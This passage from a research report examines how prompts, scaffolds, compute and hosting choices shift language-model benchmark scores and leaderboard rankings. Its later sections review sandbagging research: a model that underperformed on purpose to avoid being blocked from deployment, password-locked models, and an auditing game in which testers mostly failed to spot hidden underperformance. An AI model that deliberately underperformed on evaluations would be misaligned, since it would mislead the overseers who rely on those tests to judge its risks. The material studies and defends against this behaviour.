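| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The best method beat the standard prompt by 6 points on average. The last column shows the highest of five scores, so luck inflates it slightly, but the step-by-step prompt alone gives almost the same figures. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained the least, probably because it already reasons before answering.

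Rankings on five of the seven benchmarks changed when each model used its best prompt instead of the standard one. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, and Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% with each model's best. That lead is within the margin of error, but some others are not. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% with the standard prompt and led it by 90.7% to 84.2% with each model's best. Each score came from a single run. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the order of the six models did not change, so a party that wanted a different winner would have had to choose the benchmark as well as the prompt.

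Format can still have large effects on recent models' scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers both open and commercial models, reports that meaning-preserving changes to the input lowered benchmark scores by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of the variance in performance.

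The clearest recent case involves the official prompt for the LegalBench benchmark. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 on legal classification using this prompt, which includes worked examples. The model scored between 36% and 67% on five tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each exceeded 87%. When the researchers repeated one task with a simpler prompt, GPT-5.4's share of "yes" answers fell from 98.7% to 45.5%, close to the true share of about half. An honest tester who followed the benchmark's instructions would have reported a gap of at least 20 points on all five tasks, but on the repeated task the prompt caused most of GPT-5.4's trouble.

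### Temperature and hosting

Temperature has had little effect on average scores in some recent models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open models on 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point, and the ranking stayed the same. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports more variation among six models on engineering problems. Temperature hardly affected two Gemma 4 models, while the others did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning. One model, gpt-oss-20b, did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned at greater length.

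Temperature matters more for individual runs. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical judging prompts, agreement between runs was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A high temperature therefore gives someone who selects single runs more varied results to choose from, even when the average doesn't change.

With open models, the tester also chooses which company's servers to use. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut off answers before the advertised limit, and that one host did not receive the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

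### What a deliberate choice can achieve

In most of these experiments, researchers sampled prompts without trying to favour anyone. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, asked what a party could gain by choosing the prompt. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. Software uses these numbers to find texts with similar meanings. They ran six small models on eleven tests, with about 40 sensible prompts for each test.

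When one party set all the prompts, giving one model its best and the others their worst, any of the six models could rank first, including the one that ranked last with the default prompts. Setting the prompts for only one model had a smaller effect; bge-large rose from fifth to third with its best prompts when the others kept their defaults. This second case is more realistic for the benchmark's public leaderboard, where contributors can set their own models' prompts. The first case applies to a company that tests its rivals' models itself and publishes the comparison.

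Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that most models' published scores were above the median for their prompts. Selection would produce this pattern, but it needn't be dishonest, since a developer may publish results from the prompt that worked best during development.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared honest and motivated choices under the same conditions. They studied social science research in which a language model labels texts and a statistical test uses the labels, for example to find out whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. When there was no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. When there was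 a true effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

Multiple testing explains part of the 94.4%. At the usual 5% threshold, 56 independent tests of an effect that does not exist will produce at least one false positive about 94% of the time. But the tests here used labels for the same texts, so they were not independent, and errors in those labels caused much of the problem. A researcher who picked one reasonable combination at random would still have drawn a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models, and for half of them with the smallest.

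Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors, far less than the nature of the task did, so careful prompting offered little protection. The 94.4% figure also depended on the freedom to choose among 18 models. A party that has to defend one particular model would have fewer results to pick from.

A party can also influence a leaderboard through the questions it asks. On an arena leaderboard, users enter any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard gives each model a score ξ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB). Every vote has the same weight, so a party can raise a model's score by entering many prompts that suit the model, even if it votes honestly.

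Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated raising a model's rank by adding votes on selected prompts, using about 100,000 real votes on 55 models from the public site LMArena. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 votes in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Site operators might notice a sudden increase in Croatian prompts, but selecting prompts by qualities such as creativity or mathematical content raised models by almost as much, up to 14 places.

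A live attempt might achieve less than the simulation, which added copies of existing votes and included languages with as few as 20 recorded contests. If a model had been lucky in those 20, copying the votes preserved its advantage, which new votes would not do. The number of votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so an equal shift there might take about half a million more. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change the live rankings, for ethical reasons.

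### Spread, reach and rank

An honest tester who picks one sensible prompt gets a score somewhere within the spread, while a motivated tester can look for the prompt that gives the highest or lowest score. The results of Sclar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the difference. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of ten formats are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The honest tester's score would typically be about that far from the model's average over all formats. Choosing the best of ten formats would add about 3.8 points to that average, and also choosing the worst for an equally good rival would create a lead of 7.5 points. These figures describe a typical task for older models. Under the conventional scoring of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's results varied so much that even an honest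 tester could have got almost any score. When a judge was used that recognised the model's correct answers, a motivated tester could have gained almost nothing by choosing the prompt.

How far a model moves in a ranking also depends on how close its competitors' scores are. Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to promote were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, because a small gain took them past several at once. A rise of 15 places may therefore reflect a small change in measured quality, and a model that is well ahead can gain or lose several points without changing places.

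The largest changes in rank occurred in systems other than today's leading generative models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested embedding models with at most 0.6 billion parameters, Alzahrani and colleagues tested open models from 2024 or earlier, and Fleisig and colleagues used votes on older chatbots. Baumann and colleagues tested generative models, but only on labelling text. The evidence closest to the frontier comes from Aali and colleagues, Ku, *Brittlebench* and *Confidently Wrong*, but none of these studies searched for the best prompt for one leading model and the worst for its rival. GPT-5.4's trouble with a standard legal prompt suggests that such a search would find large gaps on particular tasks, though Ku's results suggest the gaps would be much smaller on a long multiple-choice test.

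## Experiments on scaffolds, tools and computing budgets

Testing an agent, meaning a model that works through a scaffold, requires choosing the steps the software imposes, the tools it offers, the machine's memory and when a run must stop, none of which arises in a test of single answers. Two such settings nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3. Experiments on other tasks seem to give conflicting evidence about how typical that is. In one, scores differed between scaffolds by up to 28 percentage points, while in another, two commercial scaffolds did no better than a testing organisation's own.

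### One task in three scaffolds

Suppose an agent receives a spreadsheet of a museum's paintings. It has to find the birth year of the painter with the most works and answer with only the year.

In ReAct, the standard simple design, the model alternates between writing a little reasoning and requesting an action, such as a Python command that opens the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model sees. The model can now read the column names, so it counts the works by each painter, searches the web for the painter with the most and submits a year. Every step can use what earlier steps found, but no separate step checks the answer.

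A planner-actor-rater design splits the work into three roles, each with its own prompt. The planner has no tools and writes a short list of steps, such as opening the file, counting the works and looking up the painter. The actor carries out the steps with tools and submits an answer. If the answer is "born in 1871" but the task required only the year, the rater rejects it and gives the reason. The planner then revises the list and the actor tries again. If one model plays all three roles, the rater may approve a wrong answer for the same reason the actor submitted it.

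In a plan-then-execute design, the planner writes one detailed plan, including the required format, before anyone has opened the file. An executor with tools then receives the plan in a fresh prompt. If the paintings are spread over several sheets, the executor has to improvise because the plan doesn't cover this. The design has no step for revising the plan or reviewing the result.

### A preregistered comparison on GAIA

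In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared these three designs on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The hypotheses and study design were preregistered. Five models each had three attempts at 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions, with broken-off runs counted as failures except in the last column.

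| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap | Gap without runs hit by the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

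The 28-point figure depends on how one treats an interface defect. During the experiment, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read. This error ended 314 runs, all with an Anthropic model in one of the two planning scaffolds. Excluding those runs raises Opus's best score from 70% to 84%, but this is justified only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful because the error occurred where the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the record, which happens in long runs, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions. The true gap for Opus is likely between 14 and 28 points.

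The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Opus scored almost the same on the two planning scaffolds (84% and 82%, excluding the defective runs), so most of its 28-point gap is between ReAct with a browser and the planning scaffolds with a search tool. The data therefore don't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools. Even with identical tools, Haiku scored 20 points higher with a rater than without one, and Gemini scored 11 points lower.

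Starace had predicted that the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would be less sensitive to the scaffold than Sonnet and Haiku. In a regression, sensitivity differed between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction, because Opus gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions. On the easier questions, with the defective runs excluded, the gap between scaffolds shrank with capability among Anthropic's models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The rejection of Starace's prediction is less secure than it looks, since Opus's large gain comes from the comparison with unequal tools. With equal tools, Haiku was the most sensitive model at both difficulty levels. Gemini's 11-point gap is still evidence against the idea that scaffolds stop mattering once a model is strong.

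Results for two more predictions were mixed. The planner-actor-rater design beat ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not clearly for the other two. Planning ahead did not help on questions with attached documents, but there were only 16 of these, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan, because pilot runs with reasoning had unpredictable costs. This probably enlarged the gaps, because reasoning models already do some planning and checking unprompted, so a written plan or a second look at the answer would add less. Consistent with this, the one reasoning model in the prompting experiments of Aali and colleagues gained the least from better prompts.

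Even so, the table shows GPT-5.5 leading Gemini by 7 points with ReAct and trailing it by 4 with plan-then-execute. Either company could publish a comparison that used the same scaffold for both models and showed its own model ahead.

### Why commercial scaffolds did not beat METR's

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI agents, mostly uses ReAct and its own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals; Triframe then runs only the best-rated action. Sceptics asked whether METR was underestimating models by not using Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI develop for their own models. Codex is a simple loop with an elaborate prompt and a better file editor, while Claude Code can also start helper agents.

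In February 2026, METR published a comparison of scaffolds based on the time horizons models reached with them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it can complete half the time. To check how much the results depended on the particular tasks, METR used bootstrap samples, which redraw the set of results at random and repeat the calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

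METR had an interest in this result, since its published figures would have been in doubt if the commercial scaffolds had beaten its own. It nevertheless put extra effort into getting good results from them. It looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than its own scaffolds, found correct answers that the scoring program had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. It also repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Some handicaps remained. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user, which suggests that a scaffold built for conversation is poorly suited to an unattended test.

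The findings of Starace and METR are compatible because the two tested different things. Starace measured the gap between the best and worst of three designs, one of which had different tools. Chance alone would produce a gap of a few points, and GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be little more than that. METR tested whether a specialised scaffold could improve on a competent general one, using tasks that leaned towards software work rather than web research. Its non-significant result does not rule out moderate differences, and METR thought that small changes to the commercial scaffolds might help.

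Both results fit the idea that a poor scaffold can lower a model's score a lot, while refining a good one raises it much less. If so, a party that wants a low score can shift the result further than a party that wants a high one, at least until somebody finds a better design. But no single scaffold is good for every model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

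### Larger gaps on older models

In a frequently cited comparison from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. This was not a controlled experiment, since the higher figure is the best of many teams' efforts. Public scaffolds also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which component made the difference, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out.

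Reported scores on the same kind of task have since come to vary less between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a range of 20 points between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 for GPT-4o, but about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a model that solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, switching between three open-source scaffolds changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 modestly but their running times substantially. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) also found that the scaffold changed cost more than accuracy for open-weight models.

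*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* also cites an exception, in which Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when it moved from a public scaffold to one by its developer, xAI. Some reported gaps are too noisy to mean much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a difference of 26.7 points for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but each score is based on only 15 tasks, so the difference amounts to four tasks. Repeating the same set-up could change the score by two tasks.

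Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would. In March 2024, METR reported that OpenAI's further training had raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of agent tasks by 26 points, to about 30%. METR's own work on prompts, tools and how actions were selected added another 8 points, which was not significant. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's most basic one with the same model.

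### Costs and rankings

The best source on cost is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through more than one scaffold and records the cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used its data in *Just a Wrapper?* and found that, in the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this saving to two years of falling prices. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the model did.

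These results depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured everything against the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold, and they note that many of the other scaffolds would have looked amazing against a baseline that could not call tools. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The hundredfold saving comes from comparing the cheapest ways of reaching a given accuracy with each scaffold, which may involve different models. But when the model stayed the same, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the data, found that the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, though usually less accurate.

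Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings changed too. On GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when both moved from one scaffold to the other, where 50% would mean no relationship. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Ndzomga used data on 33 scaffolds to predict how agents would perform on a full benchmark from their results on some of its tasks. For scaffolds not used to choose those tasks, the predicted ranking had a correlation of up to 0.92 with the real one, even though predictions of the scores became much worse.

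The two findings appear to conflict because the studies ranked different things. Ndzomga ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold and asked whether fewer tasks would give the same order, while Gundlach and colleagues moved models between scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculated both kinds of stability from overlapping data. Their reliability measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of variation in measured standing that reflects the difference of interest. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations on all nine benchmarks, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

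Their formula shows that adding tasks to a test cannot remove the error that comes from using few scaffolds. For models, reliability is M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s)), where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, T the variance due to particular tasks suiting particular models, S the variance due to particular scaffolds suiting particular models, and E the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × s) but not S/s. If S is as large as M, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.67 with two, however many tasks the test has. On the real benchmarks, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

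A leaderboard can therefore be dependable for choosing a product even when it is a poor guide to which company has the better model. A company whose product leads has an obvious reason to present that lead as evidence of a better model.

### Machines and internet access

Scores can change even when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's computers killed any run that exceeded this amount even briefly, whereas the official leaderboard's host was more lenient. Anthropic then tried six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and the success rate rose by a total of 6 percentage points.

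Raising resources to three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose because the extra memory made new approaches possible. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A memory limit can therefore unintentionally favour one model over another. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

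Internet access can affect a model's benchmark score more than memory does. While revising their coding benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. A scaffold may also contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues discovered, after paying for the runs, that an official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the test.

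### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sensibly states that testers should compare a system of several agents with the best single agent available at the same total cost. Deciding what counts as cost is difficult.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) contains an example in which the winner depends on which tokens are counted. It gave a single agent and a chain of agents the same budget of reasoning tokens on questions that take several steps to answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 100 tokens, the chain won by 46% to 33%. But the budget did not cover visible text, and the chain wrote 527 words of it, compared with the single agent's 138. The paper's rough estimates of reasoning and visible text add up to about 830 tokens for the chain. They add up to about 690 for a single agent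 with a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, which scored 49%. Someone could therefore report a 13-point win for the chain by counting only reasoning tokens, or a narrow win for the single agent by counting all the output. The result also depends on the size of the budget, since the single agent won by 55% to 51% when both had 1,000 reasoning tokens.

Equal limits on the number of steps do not ensure that systems take equal numbers of steps, either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that in an earlier study with equal limits, the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a multi-agent system took 27.7. Results also depend on how the single agent produces its answer. In 107 comparisons that *PACE* (2026) reanalysed, multi-agent systems were ahead in 42% when the single agent answered once, and in 25% when it answered repeatedly and took a majority vote.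 The second figure is somewhat unfair to the multi-agent systems, because the published baseline was the best score observed across several entries.

Tokens are a reasonable unit for comparing two scaffolds around one model if the count includes everything the system reads and writes. They work less well for comparing different models, whose prices per token can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices for its budget on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. Customers should care about dollars, but prices change quickly (OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release). A cost comparison should therefore include its date and the token counts, so that others can recalculate it. Time also matters to customers, but it is hard to hold fixed because it depends on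 how busy the provider's servers are.

A test meant to show what a model cannot do should not impose tight limits of any kind. The tester should raise the budget until the score levels off, as METR tried to do with 32 million tokens.

Engineering effort is the hardest of these budgets to measure and perhaps the easiest to skew. According to Starace, METR's original paper on time horizons involved two to three engineer-weeks of tuning for two of its models and less for the rest. A company can give its own agent and a rival's the same tokens, money and time, yet still get the lead it wants by spending a month tuning its own and an afternoon tuning the rival's. Testers could limit this by trying the same number of configurations for each model on practice tasks, or by letting each developer tune its own entry within a set number of hours.

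## Deliberate underperformance by models and by developers

Even when a tester provides a good scaffold, plenty of tokens and a month of tuning, a model will score low if it holds back or if its developer has arranged for it to do so. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) studies this behavior and defines sandbagging to cover developers as well as models. The word comes from sport, where a sandbagger plays below their ability to gain an advantage later.

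*Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model standing instructions to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, although it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds that leading models could do this while maintaining their scores on general tests. A model that scores low on hazardous questions but high on general tests may therefore still know the hazardous subject.

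Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave a model a reason to underperform instead of ordering it to. They told it that its goal was to advance human progress through research in mathematics and that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model did worse than when it wasn't told about the threshold, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

### Obedience or strategy

*Lessons from a Chimp*, which UK AISI staff published in July 2025, argues that such results show less than they seem to. If researchers instruct or train a model to give wrong answers and it does, the simplest explanation is that models follow instructions, which is no cause for alarm. The paper distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do unasked, and the experiment by van der Weij and colleagues tests only what a model can do. The mathematics experiment is harder to explain as obedience,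 because nobody asked for wrong answers. But the experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat to it, and the paper questions whether behaviour in such contrived scenarios predicts behaviour elsewhere.

The objection is sound when applied to the model's own tendencies, but much weaker when the developer is the suspect, because the developer needs only an obedient model, not one with plans of its own. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) compare this case to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors.

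*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by another group at UK AISI, gives two further reasons to study the problem before anyone has seen a model do it unprompted. Leading models already have many of the abilities that sandbagging requires, such as telling a test from ordinary use and matching the performance of a weaker system. Hidden underperformance could also arise by accident. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability from a model but only hide it, and then honestly report a test result that is too low.

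### Hiding an ability on purpose

When a tester fails to elicit an ability from an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model had it. Researchers avoid this problem by using model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a known trait. One example is a password-locked model, which does well on a task when the prompt contains a password and much worse when it doesn't. Researchers can use the password to find out what the model can do, then check how close a tester gets without it. If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a method that reaches 60% without it has recovered four fifths of the hidden performance.

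Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. When a task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

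The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Solutions from a mediocre model left the locked model well below its real level, no matter how many the testers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Testers without good examples can still use reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces the model's successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

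These locks may have been unusually easy to open because the researchers added them to models that had already learned the tasks. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to imitate a developer who works hard to defeat the testers.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a second type of model organism that resists elicitation better than the standard one. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it works, did not. When the task was writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant type, and a tester who can only chat with a model cannot fine-tune it. Combining techniques seemed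 to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

### An auditing game

The testers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, but Taylor and colleagues did not tell theirs. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A model counted as a sandbagger if a password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. Two of the three harmless models had quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning, so that the blue team could also fail by flagging a harmless model. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which training was allowed.

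To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, no training | Blue team's probability, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one computer-security test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
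| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models at first and two at the end. Coin tosses would have been right about two and a half on average. In its first report, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the high probabilities overstate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded bold answers, but that does not explain why so many of those answers were wrong.

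The blue team's most instructive mistake was to read Yew's ordinary errors as signs of concealment. Yew was a copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, padded to look larger. The team had the original for comparison and knew it was harmless, but they expected more from Yew because of its apparent size. A critic who is sure that a company's model must be better than its published scores could easily make the same mistake.

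Reading transcripts worked fairly well in a practice round with two cruder sandbaggers. The blue team detected one, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. In the real game, reading transcripts turned up no evidence against Cedar, but an automated reader accused Baobab, partly because its score of 49.9% on a science test seemed too close to 50% to be natural.

Prompting worked no better. The team tried more than sixteen prompts, looking for a suspiciously large improvement, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. Prompts unrelated to the task also raised scores (the collection included Bible verses). Earlier experiments had measured this sensitivity to prompt wording, and here it hid the signal the team was looking for.

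Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, gave the best evidence in the first phase. They gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests. However, they failed on Oak and responded to harmless stylistic quirks in other models, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the readings.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task revealed that Cedar was holding back. The team ran out of time before trying it on the one test where Oak held back, but Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that it would have exposed Oak too. The method also raised some harmless models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on the science test. Oak's score rose by about 35 points, although its password raised it by only 13, so the size of the gain was a poor guide to how much the model had been hiding. At noughts and crosses, most models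 reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the demonstrated moves.

It was therefore easier to bring out a hidden ability than to prove that a model had been hiding it. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score without settling intent, provided the demonstration did not give away the answers. Someone accusing a developer of sandbagging has to prove intent, and a 10-point gain after fine-tuning does not prove it.

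The exercise involved ten model organisms, counting the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to yield error rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. Because the red team directly trained the models to underperform, the game resembles a dishonest developer's behaviour more than a scheming model's. A model that reasoned openly about its strategy might be easier to catch.

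### Two later detectors

In April 2026, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues) reported a signal on the same two sandbaggers using a different approach, a small add-on trained to make a model describe behaviours it has picked up in training. The researchers prepared several hundred variants of one base model, each with a known peculiarity, and trained a single adapter to make every variant report its own. On a separate benchmark of 56 models with hidden undesirable behaviours, an automated investigator identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

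With the adapter attached, Cedar and Oak reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. Models from the benchmark that were hiding something other than sandbagging reported it in 15.8% of theirs, so a sandbagging model is about twice as likely to give such a report. If a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, one such report should raise that to about 19%. More answers from the same model would help, but less than their number suggests, because a model that triggers one false report will probably trigger others.

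Shenoy and colleagues write that earlier methods had found no signal in these models, which is too harsh, since the probes had picked out Cedar and fine-tuning had exposed both sandbaggers. The adapter works only on descendants of the base model it was trained for. Baobab, Maple and Yew came from other base models, so the result does not show whether an adapter would have cleared them. The adapter also did not correctly describe what either sandbagger was doing.

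*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to 100 two-choice questions will get about 50 right by guessing, and will get 35 or fewer right less than 0.2% of the time. A patient who scores 30 must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. A score this far below chance is strong evidence of faking, but even people who are faking rarely score that low.

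Cacioli preregistered a trial of this idea on three small models, using ten-option questions in four subjects, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli prompted each model to underperform deliberately. Accuracy did not fall significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject; the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models largely did not follow the instruction. Llama-3-8B did, but mostly by favouring two options in the middle of the list, which made up 58% of its answers. Under this prompt, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

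The two models that ignored the instruction could avoid right answers when the prompt was more specific. When told to pick the least likely option, both scored well below chance in most subjects, and one scored just 2.4% in economics. A score below chance would thus be good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score at or above chance is weak evidence either way. Cacioli suggests checking for a shift in which answer positions a model favours, which would have caught Llama at once. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cautions that this sign may not work on a more sophisticated model. The leading models of 2026 may also not behave like these three.

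### When a failed elicitation sets an upper limit

Since detection is unreliable, it matters whether a tester who tried hard to elicit an ability and failed can conclude that the model lacks it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an analysis from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out the conditions that would justify this conclusion. For a tester who fine-tunes a model on some tasks and then measures it on others, the argument has three premises.

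1. If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks. With many tasks and a random split this is plausible. With ten tasks split into two groups of five, the only task on which the model holds back may land in the test group, where training never touches it.
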